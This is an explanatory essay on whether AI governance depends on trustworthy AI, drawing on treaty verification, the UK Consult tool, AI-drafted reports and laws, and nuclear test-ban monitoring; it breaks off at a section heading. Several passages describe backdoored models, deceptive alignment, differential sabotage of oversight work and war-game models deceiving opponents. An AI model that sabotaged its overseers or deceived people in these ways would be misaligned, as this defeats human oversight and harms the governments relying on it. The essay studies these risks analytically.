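# Does governing AI require trustworthy AI? Policymaking, treaty verification and enforcement

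## The claim that governing AI requires trustworthy AI

AI governance is the set of laws, treaties, standards and institutions through which societies try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. AI alignment is a narrower, technical field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. People who worry about advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed human experts at most intellectual work, disagree about which of the two deserves priority. Governance-first plans rely mainly on governance rather than alignment to make such systems safe. One objection is that these plans also depend on alignment, because governments would need AI they can trust to analyse policy, check compliance and act on breaches in time.

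Verification means finding out whether a party keeps to an agreed rule. Enforcement means stopping or penalising a breach once someone has found it. A final judgement on whether a breach has occurred comes between the two. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms for controlling AI chips, divides the work more finely, separating monitoring (detecting what the chips are doing) from verification (proving that a party's claims are true). AI could be used at any of these stages, or earlier, when officials are deciding what the rule should be.

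### Why some plans put politics first

*The current bottleneck is political will*, a mid-2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, argues for political action on the grounds that AI companies neglect safety measures the field already knows. In ratings by the organisation SaferAI, the best company scores 35%, while a company that adopted every good practice found in the industry would score 59%. The essay also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, who thinks that about 40 known measures, none apparently very hard, would remove much of the misalignment problem if companies had the time and will to adopt them. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% with roughly today's effort and about 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. He has since lowered his estimate of the reduction. Part of the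 reduction comes from the time an agreement would allow for technical safety work, so the figures hardly show that alignment is dispensable.

Misuse is a separate reason, because a system that faithfully serves its users will also serve malicious ones. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) accept that misaligned AI could be catastrophic, but argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse by people. They count good governance among the essential remedies. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more broadly that training cannot solve alignment once and for all, that no one can verify it, and that it should complement political and institutional measures rather than replace them.

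Governance-first planners disagree about how hard alignment is, and how much the reply can weaken their case depends on which view they hold. Someone who shares Shlegeris's optimism can answer that trustworthy AI will be available when a treaty needs it. That answer assumes the remaining work will get done. As the alignment researcher Jan Leike remarks in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a problem can be solvable without having been solved yet. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cannot give this answer. They propose a halt led by the United States and China because superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might prove misaligned. Their treaty has to rely on people, chips and sensors, or on the present-day AI that it would leave in use.

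### The reply in four steps

There seems to be no standard statement of the reply, so the version below is a reconstruction from pieces that several writers state.

1. Governing advanced AI takes more analysis, more checking and faster action than people can supply.
2. States will therefore use AI systems for much of this work.
3. Untrustworthy AI systems in these roles would corrupt the advice, the inspections or the enforcement.
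4. A governance-first plan therefore works only if trustworthy AI is available, and so presupposes the alignment that it treated as secondary.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, comes closest to saying outright that governing AI requires trustworthy AI. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* discusses using AI labour to help slow AI development, and adds that this labour "will need, itself, to be suitably safe". His earlier essay *AI for AI safety* takes seriously a sharper objection, that AI systems capable and empowered enough to help much with safety might also be in a position to disempower humanity, in which case people would need substantial alignment before they could use them safely. He quotes Leahy and colleagues, who in 2024 criticised plans to align AI with the help of AI as an "ordering error". They were writing about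 alignment research rather than treaties, but their objection is similar.

Lizka Vaintrob of the research organisation Forethought supports the first premise in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025). Vaintrob argues that normal levels of government competence may not cope with the complexity and speed of AI-driven problems, and that without better compliance tools, AI companies and their systems may start taking consequential actions that regulators neither understand nor supervise. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) most directly denies the premise. This guest commentary proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of computer use. The proposal requires political will but no new technology. However, the inspectors might direct AI agents, possibly the inspected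 company's own, to read through the records and flag possible violations. People would judge every flagged case, but nobody would check the records the agents had passed over. The commentary is therefore better evidence that people can keep the final judgement than that they can do all the reading.

The second premise is a forecast, and the record so far is mixed. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) says that AI systems already play a part in AI governance and that practitioners will probably delegate more as the systems improve and the work gets harder. Vaintrob, however, found that the US government was well behind the private sector in adopting AI in early 2025. Private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense alone accounted for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts. She expected the gap to widen,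 and feared that after a crisis agencies would rush to adopt AI and cut corners on testing and security. Slow adoption would then delay the problem in the third premise and make it worse when it came.

The third premise has the most support. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses using AI monitors to keep up with the scale and speed of other AI agents, and notes that the monitors are open to the same risks as the agents they watch. If using them leads people to rely on AI more, a failure will spread further. Carlsmith adds the possibility of differential sabotage, in which a power-seeking system does ordinary work well and sabotages only the work meant to restrain AI. A good record in tax administration would then be weak evidence of how the same system would behave as a treaty inspector.

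Caputo's comparison with administrative law, however, points to a gap between the third premise and the conclusion. Legislatures already delegate to agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their original purpose. Administrative law manages this risk without a guarantee of loyalty, through rules about when legislatures may delegate, what they may delegate and which procedures keep the agency in line. Courts can question officials and more or less keep up with their work, whereas Caputo worries that people may be unable to understand an AI system's decisions or to tell whether they serve the user. Still, the comparison shows that the conclusion follows only where nobody could catch and correct the corruption with reasonable effort and expense, a condition the argument leaves unstated.

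The conclusion also treats "aligned" as if it meant "trustworthy". The argument needs AI that is competent at its task, honest about it and free of hidden loyalties, and alignment secures only part of that. A well-meaning system can be incompetent, and a system aligned with the company that built it can be disloyal to the ministry that bought it. Alignment also wouldn't be enough to produce governance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which a US company solves the key alignment problems and sets a superhuman AI to run a global monitoring regime. Even in that scenario, putting the regime in place takes substantial trust, political support and time for research and development.

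### What the argument runs together

A government can use an AI system and still check its work. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people can often confirm a chain of reasoning they could not have found themselves. A state with weaker models might therefore question a rival's stronger model and cross-examine its answers without assuming anything about its loyalties. Shulman described an early experiment in which Redwood Research had OpenAI's GPT-4 solve programming problems by writing code with hidden backdoors, then tested procedures for getting correct code from the model without letting any backdoor through. The procedures helped but were not perfect. Such checks work well for things a system produces, such as a proof, a program or an accusation, but poorly for omissions. To confirm a report that there is nothing to find, an inspector must repeat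 the search or plant known violations to see whether the system detects them, and a deceptive system might learn to expect such tests.

A second confusion is between software with a fixed job and agents, which plan and act over many steps towards a goal. Much of the software that governments might use has a fixed job, such as sorting signals or matching records. It can be wrong, and someone can tamper with it, but it has no aims of its own and engineers can measure its error rate on known cases. The deeper worries about alignment concern agents. Carlsmith thinks there may be a large range of narrower, less agentic designs that give many of the same benefits. He mentions a 2025 proposal by Anthony Aguirre to build "tool AI" and give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, though he suspects the sacrifice would be greater than Aguirre hopes. If narrow software can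 do a governance task, the argument largely doesn't apply to that task, whether or not agents can be trusted.

Even trustworthy AI may not be demonstrably trustworthy, meaning trustworthy in a way that a sceptical outsider, such as a rival state, can check. Shulman says the ability of different parties to confirm that an AI is honest could be an "absolutely critical linchpin", but he is not optimistic about it. Russia or China cannot buy a large American software product and find every flaw in it. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret password, then act against its users. Sharing the source code helps, but people have slipped vulnerabilities into open-source projects too, and a country with a lead in AI may refuse to hand over the model that gives it bargaining power.

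Testing a model's behaviour does not close this gap. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural assurance, distinguishes whether evidence satisfies a rule (legal sufficiency) from whether an independent verifier can get the access that such evidence implicitly requires (verification feasibility). It considers mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, necessary but not yet sufficient for high-stakes verification. A state might therefore have an excellent AI inspector but be unable to prove to anyone else that the inspector is excellent.

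Proof matters because restraint can depend on what each side believes about the other. In a simple example from Carlsmith, each of two countries faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has a strong reason to rush as well. A country that expects restraint may well prefer restraint, since rushing would add 40 percentage points of risk. A treaty's inspectors can give both countries reason to expect restraint, but if only one country trusts the inspectors, they reassure only that country.

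Finally, governing today's AI differs from governing superhuman AI. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), weaker supervisors can now partly oversee stronger models, and current interpretability methods work on commercial models but extract individual features rather than explain decisions. The hard case is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears aligned during evaluation but pursues other goals in deployment. A more capable model could presumably deceive the same examiners for longer. The argument that governing AI requires trustworthy AI may therefore be strong for systems whose work officials can no longer follow, even if it is weak for systems they can audit.

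### The circle

The reply also raises a problem of order. Carlsmith's basic case for restraint is that safety research takes time, even when AI does most of it, and that slowing development provides that time. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists AI tools for negotiation, verification and enforcement as ways to help rivals go slowly enough to be justifiably confident that AI is safe. If both points are taken in their strictest form, neither step can come first, because a slowdown requires trustworthy AI to police it and nobody can make AI trustworthy without a slowdown.

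The strict form of the claim is probably too strong, because trustworthiness comes in degrees. The AI that reads a company's records may be much weaker than the AI whose development the treaty restrains. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety work and coordination, but cannot disempower humanity given the precautions around them. States could use AI at that level to hold back the next level, and repeat this at each stage. He is far from sure that this would work. The sweet spot may not exist, development may pass through it too quickly to matter, or people may fail to get useful work out of the systems in it.

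A slowdown could also begin without AI inspectors. AI Frontiers' commentary suggests that human inspection alone could sustain many years of delay, during which the two governments could develop better verification. A single developer or country with a lead could use the time to work on safety without any inspections, but only for as long as the lead lasts.

Neither escape removes the eventual need for alignment. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would last until AI development can proceed without the risks they fear. A commenter on *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* argues that if nobody ever solves technical alignment, the only safe option left is to hold off building human-level general AI forever. Carlsmith doubts that a ban would hold for even several decades, given the number of actors who could develop AI unsafely, the chance that a new government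 pulls out and the difficulty of restricting research on algorithms. A plan may therefore work without aligned AI as its inspector but still need someone to align AI before the agreement fails. This dependence on alignment differs from the one that the reply's conclusion asserts, and it leaves open whether people can run the agreement in the meantime.

### Four questions for each case

How far the reply reaches depends on the function that a government hands over. Four questions bring out the differences.

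1. Who makes the final judgement? An official who can reject a machine's finding is in a different position from one who learns of a sanction after the machine has imposed it. The official also needs the time and the evidence to disagree.
2. Can people check the output more cheaply than the system produced it? If they can, an untrusted system may still be useful. The answer may differ between what the system reports and what it leaves out.
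3. What follows if the system is wrong or disloyal? An error that someone notices and reverses within a week calls for much less trust than one that lets a secret training run finish or starts a military response.
4. Must a rival trust it too? A ministry can test a domestic tool to its own satisfaction. A treaty partner will want grounds for trust that do not depend on the word of the state that built the machine.

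## Policy analysis: the British Consult tool and AI advisers to governments

Before a government can check or enforce a rule, someone has to work out what the rule should be by collecting opinions, reading evidence, drafting text and estimating its likely effects as law. In an abstract carried by Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026), Mauro Zamboni of Stockholm University separates two functions of legislatures. They gather, organise and compare knowledge, and they exercise judgement, which depends on their democratic authority. Sorting public comments on a proposal belongs to the first function and is fairly easy to check, while advice on how to handle a pandemic involves both and is much harder to check.

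### Sorting replies with Consult

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year to gather comments on proposals. Some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials traditionally read a subset, agree on a list of recurring points, called themes, and then read every response and note which themes it mentions. The Incubator for AI, a technical team inside the government, built a tool called Consult to do most of this reading. Its *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes how the tool works.

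1. For each question in the consultation, software groups similar responses and proposes a long list of themes. It uses every available response rather than a sample.
2. The officials in charge of the policy go through the list and add, reword or delete themes.
3. Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, assign one or more of the approved themes to each response.
4. A dashboard shows how often each theme appears. Officials read the original responses there and write up the findings.

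The evaluation used a consultation by the Department for Work and Pensions on reforming disability and health benefits. A group of 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses to its 17 questions. Of these, 70,738 each went to a single reviewer, who left the themes Consult had assigned unchanged in 73% of cases. For the other 17,000, two reviewers worked independently on each response, and their final answers were identical 65% of the time.

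The evaluation also reports an F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers. F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted and R is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult had found. A perfect match scores 1. If Consult assigns theme A and the reviewer's final themes are A and C, P is 1, R is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. The average F1 over all responses was 0.816 between Consult and a single reviewer, and 0.710 between pairs of reviewers.

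The evaluation's design doesn't quite support the Incubator for AI's conclusion that Consult is at least as good as a human process. Reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own, and a busy person may well accept a plausible set of ticked boxes. The median review took 19 seconds. The comparison between pairs of reviewers has another weakness, because both reviewers began with the same ticked boxes. When two people each make a few different changes to the same answer, their versions differ more from each other than from the original. Consult's higher score is therefore to be expected, even if people starting from a blank form would have chosen different themes.

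The Department for Transport has a similar tool and did test it against people who had not seen its answers. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.75 for that blind test and 0.93 for live consultations in which researchers corrected the tool's output. The two scores come from different sets of questions, so the gap may not be entirely due to researchers seeing the tool's answers first. Still, 0.75 is probably the better estimate of how well such a tool performs alone.

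Omissions are usually the hard part of checking an AI system, and both tools make them. Reviewers checking Consult's output added 19,047 theme labels and removed only 6,498. In the blind test, the transport tool found only about 75% of the themes that human analysts had found. The Department for Transport therefore has officials read a random sample of responses before they approve the list of themes. A statistical model estimates how many they must read to be about 95% confident that no main theme is missing. This check would work even against a dishonest tool if officials draw the sample after the tool has finished, because the tool's output cannot then depend on which responses they read. But the sample is likely to miss an important point that only a handful of people raised.

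Officials mainly want Consult to show which themes are most common, and most of its errors hardly matter for that purpose. Across the 140 themes that appeared in at least 5% of responses to their question, the reviewers' corrections moved a theme by half a place in the ranking on average, and only four themes moved by more than two places. Consult also performed about equally well on responses from people with and without a disability.

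Consult's results on responses submitted through a third-party campaign website are harder to interpret. Its F1 scores against two reviewers were only about 0.46 and 0.42, while the reviewers scored about 0.48 against each other. In a second round with single reviewers, the score rose to about 0.86. The Incubator for AI finds this encouraging, but an increase that large probably has more to do with how the reviewers worked than with how Consult performed. The Department for Transport makes the related point that experts legitimately disagree about themes and a perfect score is often unattainable.

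The government had already tried Consult on two other live exercises before the benefits consultation. Think Digital Partners (2025) reported that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. At 19 seconds each, they could have checked about 4,200 responses in that time, so they presumably checked a sample. The Cabinet Office put Consult's agreement with human analysts at 83%, compared with 55% between two human teams. French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) evaluated Consult's first live use, on Scottish rules for cosmetic procedures, in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*. They found that it had an F1 score of 0.76 and ranked themes in almost the same order as expert reviewers did.

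It is less clear how much checking will continue. The UK government promised at the time of the Scottish trial that officials would always review both the themes and the way Consult sorts responses into them. The Department for Transport now recommends making formal review of the sorting optional for its own tool, saying people's time is better spent on the list of themes and the final synthesis. That may be a sensible use of time, but public acceptance depends partly on the checking. Nesta, a British innovation charity, held discussions with 144 members of the public, most of whom were comfortable with Consult because it handles a small part of the process, has human oversight and makes no decisions.

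A government can use Consult without having solved alignment. It needs to know the tool's error rate, which it can measure by having people read some of the responses. The code is public, an error is usually reversible, and no foreign rival has to trust the result.

### Drafts that nobody checked

People may not check an output even when they can. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later a journalist passed on a list of errors that an academic had noticed. According to letters and emails in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*, the report attributed two nonexistent books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford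 and cited one of them on five pages. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title.

Deloitte's staff had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and the firm accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but complained that nobody had told it AI was behind the false references. It asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11. According to TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI*, Deloitte agreed to repay that instalment of the A$440,000 contract, and the corrected report dropped more than a dozen false references. Deloitte (2025) apologised and admitted that its staff had not followed the appropriate review processes.

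Deloitte also rewrote the faulty summary of the court case, which concerned Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. It maintained that none of the changes affected its findings, and DEWR (2025) described them as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. The findings may well be sound, since the work mainly examined software and business rules. But if a recommendation stays the same after its source is removed, it did not depend on that source, and readers had no way of knowing this. The original mistake was a well-known kind of AI error and not the result of a hidden loyalty, and both the consultancy and the ministry missed it, although a library search would have revealed it.

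The same thing has happened with the text of a law. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) describes how Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, asked ChatGPT in December 2025 to adapt another county's proposed rules on data centres. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute and wrote most of the final ordinance, including the standards for water and noise. The city council passed it 3–0 less than three months later, after one member praised the work without knowing who had written it. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the ordinance referred to a zoning district the city apparently doesn't have. The city's water superintendent did not recognise one of its fees and called another a mistake. The council later rescinded the ordinance.

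Spell had a free account with limited access to OpenAI's best models, so the errors are weak evidence about what AI can do. They are better evidence about oversight, because the elected people who made the final judgement had little idea what they were judging. The case also blurs Zamboni's distinction, because a water fee looks like a drafting detail but is a policy decision.

Larger legislatures employ specialists to catch such mistakes, but the specialists are struggling too. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico investigation of the office of lawyers that prepares bills for the US House of Representatives. An anonymous person who has advised the office said that its lawyers now spend more time fixing AI-drafted bills than they would need to write them from scratch. This is one person's assessment rather than a measurement, but if it is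 right, the lawyers would be better off without the AI drafts. The office had 78 attorneys in the first session of the current Congress, and it prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress, which ended in January 2025. Its attorneys' average experience has fallen by 22% since the 116th Congress.

The most ambitious known plan is at the US Department of Transportation, whose rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department intended to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days. He wanted rules that were "good enough" rather than perfect, according to notes of the meeting. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work, and one employee took this to mean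 that people would only proofread. In the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text of the rule. The department had already used AI to draft one unpublished aviation rule.

*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes the plan as part of a wider pattern in which the administration cuts the federal workforce while trying to rescind many regulations, and turns to AI to make up for the lost staff. The Department of Transportation had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, so it had fewer people to check drafts just as it planned to produce more of them. Courts remain a later safeguard because federal law requires agencies to show reasoned decision-making. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*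 (2026) reports former officials' warning that judges may overturn actions associated with AI. However, a court reviews a rule only when someone sues, and its review may come long after the rule has taken effect.

### Shulman's honest advisers

A false citation is easy to spot once someone checks it, but an official may not learn for years, if ever, whether advice about an uncertain future was good. Carl Shulman's 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours is one of the fullest accounts of how governments might use AI for such advice. His main example reimagines the COVID-19 pandemic as if everyone had access to a very capable and honest AI adviser.

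Shulman puts the economic damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion and argues that, given the yearly chance of a pandemic, spending $100 billion a year on prevention would have been worthwhile. An AI adviser that politicians believed could have made the case for that spending before the outbreak. When the first patients appeared in Wuhan, local officials had career reasons to play down bad news. They could have followed an AI adviser's recommendation and pointed to it if anyone blamed them, while national leaders received an independent forecast of how much the outbreak might hurt them.

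In the United States, the adviser would have told the White House that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was blocking other laboratories' tests while its own was failing. It would have recommended far more spending on Operation Warp Speed, the programme to mass-produce vaccines before trials had finished, and named the committees and regulations that were holding up the trials. Shulman expects politicians to listen partly out of self-interest, since the adviser could explain how each choice would affect their chances of re-election. If voters could see the same advice, a politician who ignored it and failed would look much worse.

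Much of this depends on judgements that no one could have verified in 2020. Nobody can rerun the pandemic with a larger vaccine budget, and a government that spent heavily and prevented an outbreak would have no outbreak to show that the spending was needed. The officials in the story therefore have to trust the adviser. Shulman illustrates the danger with a government that asks ChatGPT how to regulate Google or OpenAI and receives a proposal that suits the company that made the chatbot. An official couldn't tell from the answer alone whether the advice was honest.

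The claim that governance needs trustworthy AI looks much stronger for this function than for Consult. Officials can reject the advice, so they formally keep the final judgement. But if they cannot evaluate it, they can only accept it, ignore it or ask someone else.

### Comparing the answers of rival models

Shulman proposes that parties that distrust each other compare answers from their own AI models. Each party would train a model, or take an existing one, and train it further to predict events accurately. It would then examine the model's internal computations to find what the model represents as true, rather than what users might like to hear. If computer scientists on the left and the right, or in different countries, follow the same procedure and get the same result, a politician who understands none of the details has a reason to believe it. Shulman compares this to geology, where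 scientists of many religions agree on the age of the dinosaurs although their creation stories conflict.

The method is well suited to detecting an adviser that favours its maker, because two makers with opposed interests would have to bias their models in the same direction for the bias to go unnoticed. But whether their interests are opposed depends on the question. OpenAI and Google compete for customers, yet both might benefit from light regulation of AI, so agreement between their models on that subject would be poor evidence that their advice is unbiased. It is therefore important that political rivals or governments do some of the training themselves.

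Agreement between models is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct if the models learned from the same material. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they always agree and are still right only 80% of the time. Real models presumably fall in between, because developers draw on much of the same public text and use similar methods. Further training by each party may not remove an error the models learned from that text.

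Shulman himself identifies a related limit on training for accuracy, which is that large events provide few independent cases to learn from. A developer can collect a million independent examples of what happened to individual workers in a given year, but the world economy has only one history. Correcting a model on whether there was a recession in 2008 also gives it information about unemployment and health in the following years, so questions about those outcomes no longer test it fairly. Rival parties would also all be using the same few cases.

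For questions without a known answer, Shulman would test methods of reasoning on questions where the answer is known, then extend the ones that work. Developers could, for example, give a model only the information available in 1900 and see whether it anticipates quantum mechanics. They could also train a model to lie and check whether a set of rules for good reasoning exposes the lies. If even a very capable model trained to lie cannot deceive people while following the rules, an honest model's answers under the same rules deserve some confidence.

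This might work for an adviser that is merely inaccurate, but one with its own aims could answer every testable question correctly and slant only its other answers. Carlsmith worries about this kind of differential sabotage. Comparing the adviser's answers with those of other models would expose it only if those models lacked the same aims or could recognise a bad argument. Some policy disputes are also partly about values. Shulman notes that such disputes often contain false factual claims, as when opponents of women's entry into a profession argued that women did not want to enter it. Better evidence can correct those claims, but it cannot settle how much economic loss is worth accepting to save a life.

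Finally, the remedy requires several parties to have models of similar quality. Shulman expects this to be relatively easy in a mature society, where any country can train its own adviser from textbook knowledge, and hardest early on, when one company or state is far ahead. Most decisions about how to govern advanced AI would be made in that early period. He suggests that people trusted by different factions should help create and audit the models. Within the United States, for example, he says Republicans might believe unwelcome answers from Elon Musk's Grok because they would not suspect that political opponents had built it.

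### How good the advice is now

Language models have become good at forecasting since 2024, when Shulman said they were not yet very good at it. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won the latest round by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In the latest round, four of the ten professionals still individually scored higher than every bot.

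Other comparisons give similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled forecasters on its own benchmark. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year before the article that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that bots took the top two places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines.

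These contests make Shulman's vision more plausible, at least in terms of accuracy. They also show that adding more models has limits. In the summer round, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, perhaps because weak bots lowered the average or because the bots shared errors that averaging could not cancel. In either case, a government would have to know which advisers to include. Forecasting contests also use questions whose answers become public within months, and a wrong forecast has no obvious benefit for the bot's maker. If a minister asks what would happen under a law that parliament then rejects, no outcome will ever show whether the advice was right.

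Policy advice also requires open-ended analysis, at which AI models have done less well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempts and have trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a drawback in an adviser that has to weigh its own analysis against a civil servant's.

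A set of war games raises doubts about language models' judgement rather than their skill. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models could signal one intention and act on another, and sometimes deceived their opponents this way. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare, but no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when losing badly.

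Newer models have since replaced all three, and playing a leader in a game is different from advising a real one. Still, the result is relevant to Shulman's remedy, because the three models came from competing companies and none of them conceded. A president who consulted all three might have mistaken a shared disposition for independent confirmation.

### Officials as a check on rulers

Better advisers might also create a political problem that alignment does not solve. Rulers now depend on thousands of officials to inform them and carry out their decisions. Those officials can object, delay, warn the public or resign, and a leader who expects this has a reason to abandon the worst ideas early. An AI system that faithfully served the leader would not resist in these ways. On this view, replacing officials with perfectly aligned AI could make government worse, because the AI would be aligned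 with the person in charge.

Shulman makes a similar argument about soldiers and police. Democracies avoid coups partly because the people who would have to carry one out may refuse, and AI could suddenly replace many of those people. He would therefore require AI systems in such roles to reject illegal orders and to resist any unlawful attempt to reprogram them. Several political factions would audit the systems, and changing the systems' rules would need broad consent, perhaps a supermajority. He also suggests very fast judicial review and more frequent elections, though he expects inertia to make such reforms difficult.

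The usual reply is that governments can add AI to the civil service without removing anyone. Ministers could take advice from AI while independent auditors used other AI systems to monitor the ministers. A more productive state might also choose to employ more people. Officials also do not always restrain bad decisions. In Shulman's account of the pandemic, local officials in Wuhan had reasons to hide the outbreak, and an American agency delayed testing.

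That account also supports the objection. Shulman sees a benefit in AI advisers for a president who wants faster vaccines but lacks enough trusted experts to push the policy through. The same shortage holds back a president who wants to ignore a court or rig an election. Whether AI advisers weaken this check depends on how many officials keep their jobs and their power to refuse orders, and rulers who find officials inconvenient have the least reason to keep them.

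## Nuclear test-ban monitoring: software detects, governments judge

Treaty verification deals with narrower questions than policy advice does. Nobody can know how a pandemic would have gone under a different budget, but whether a country set off a nuclear explosion on a given day is a question of fact. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, has a worldwide monitoring system to detect them. Software first searches for suspicious signals, analysts correct its results, and governments decide what the results mean.

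The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in 1996, but it has still not entered into force, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) notes. All 44 states listed in its annex must ratify it first. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the monitoring, stated that 178 states had ratified by February 2026, but nine of the 44 had not. The United States and China were among the nine. The sensors and the data centre operate anyway, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

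The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations (CTBTO, 2023). Of these, 170 are seismic stations, which measure ground movement. Another 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 11 detect sound waves in the oceans, and 80 sample the air for radioactive material. With the laboratories that analyse the samples, the complete system will have 337 facilities, of which 307 were running in February 2026.

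### From a tremor to a bulletin

The network's seismic stations send their recordings to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna, where software compares the average strength of the ground movement at each station over a short period with the average over a longer one. When the ratio passes a threshold, the software records a detection, with its time, direction, strength and probable wave type. Up to 90% of detections are false, according to *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013), which proposed a replacement for part of the software. The software can also lose real events. *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Wang, Bittner and colleagues, 2023) describes a magnitude 4.4 tremor off central Chile that eight stations picked up. The detections were real, but the software named the wrong wave type for nearly every station and lost the event.

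Another program at the data centre then works out which detections came from the same event. It produces three lists, after about one, four and six hours, using more data each time. The Chilean tremor was in the first list but not in the second or third. The wrong wave types may be the reason, since the program uses wave types to match detections from different stations.

Analysts then review the third list. They delete false events, correct the timing and location of real ones, and look for events the software missed, which is how they restored the Chilean tremor. Colleagues check their work. Every event the analysts confirm enters the Late Event Bulletin. Those that at least three of the 50 main seismic stations recorded well enough also enter the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which goes to governments. Finally, an automatic filter screens out events that look natural or non-nuclear, as Villagrán,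 Mialle and Graham explain in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*.

The analysts add many events to the software's list and reject many others. Wang and colleagues found that analysts had added 27% of the events in the Late Event Bulletin between January 2010 and November 2022, or about 36 a day. A different method of matching the lists put the share at 36%. Qorbani reports that from 1999 to 2023 the software proposed about 1.27 million events, while the Late Event Bulletin contained 945,000. If analysts added 27% of the bulletin's events throughout that period, about 690,000 came from the software, and the analysts rejected roughly 46% of its proposals. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' estimate that about half of the software's events were spurious.

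Most of the events the software misses are small, so these error rates are less alarming than they would be for large explosions. The software detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, the first of which was only magnitude 4.1. Events that analysts add by searching make up about 17% of the Reviewed Event Bulletin, and in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, Ali and Alamneh found that a great majority of them are below magnitude 4.

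Qorbani estimates that at least 20% of the workload exceeds the capacity of the analysts' unit, which often needs two outside helpers. Looking for smaller explosions would greatly increase the workload, because earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. The test ban therefore somewhat supports the premise that verification takes more checking than people can do, at least for a treaty meant to catch very small violations.

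### How NET-VISA finds missed events

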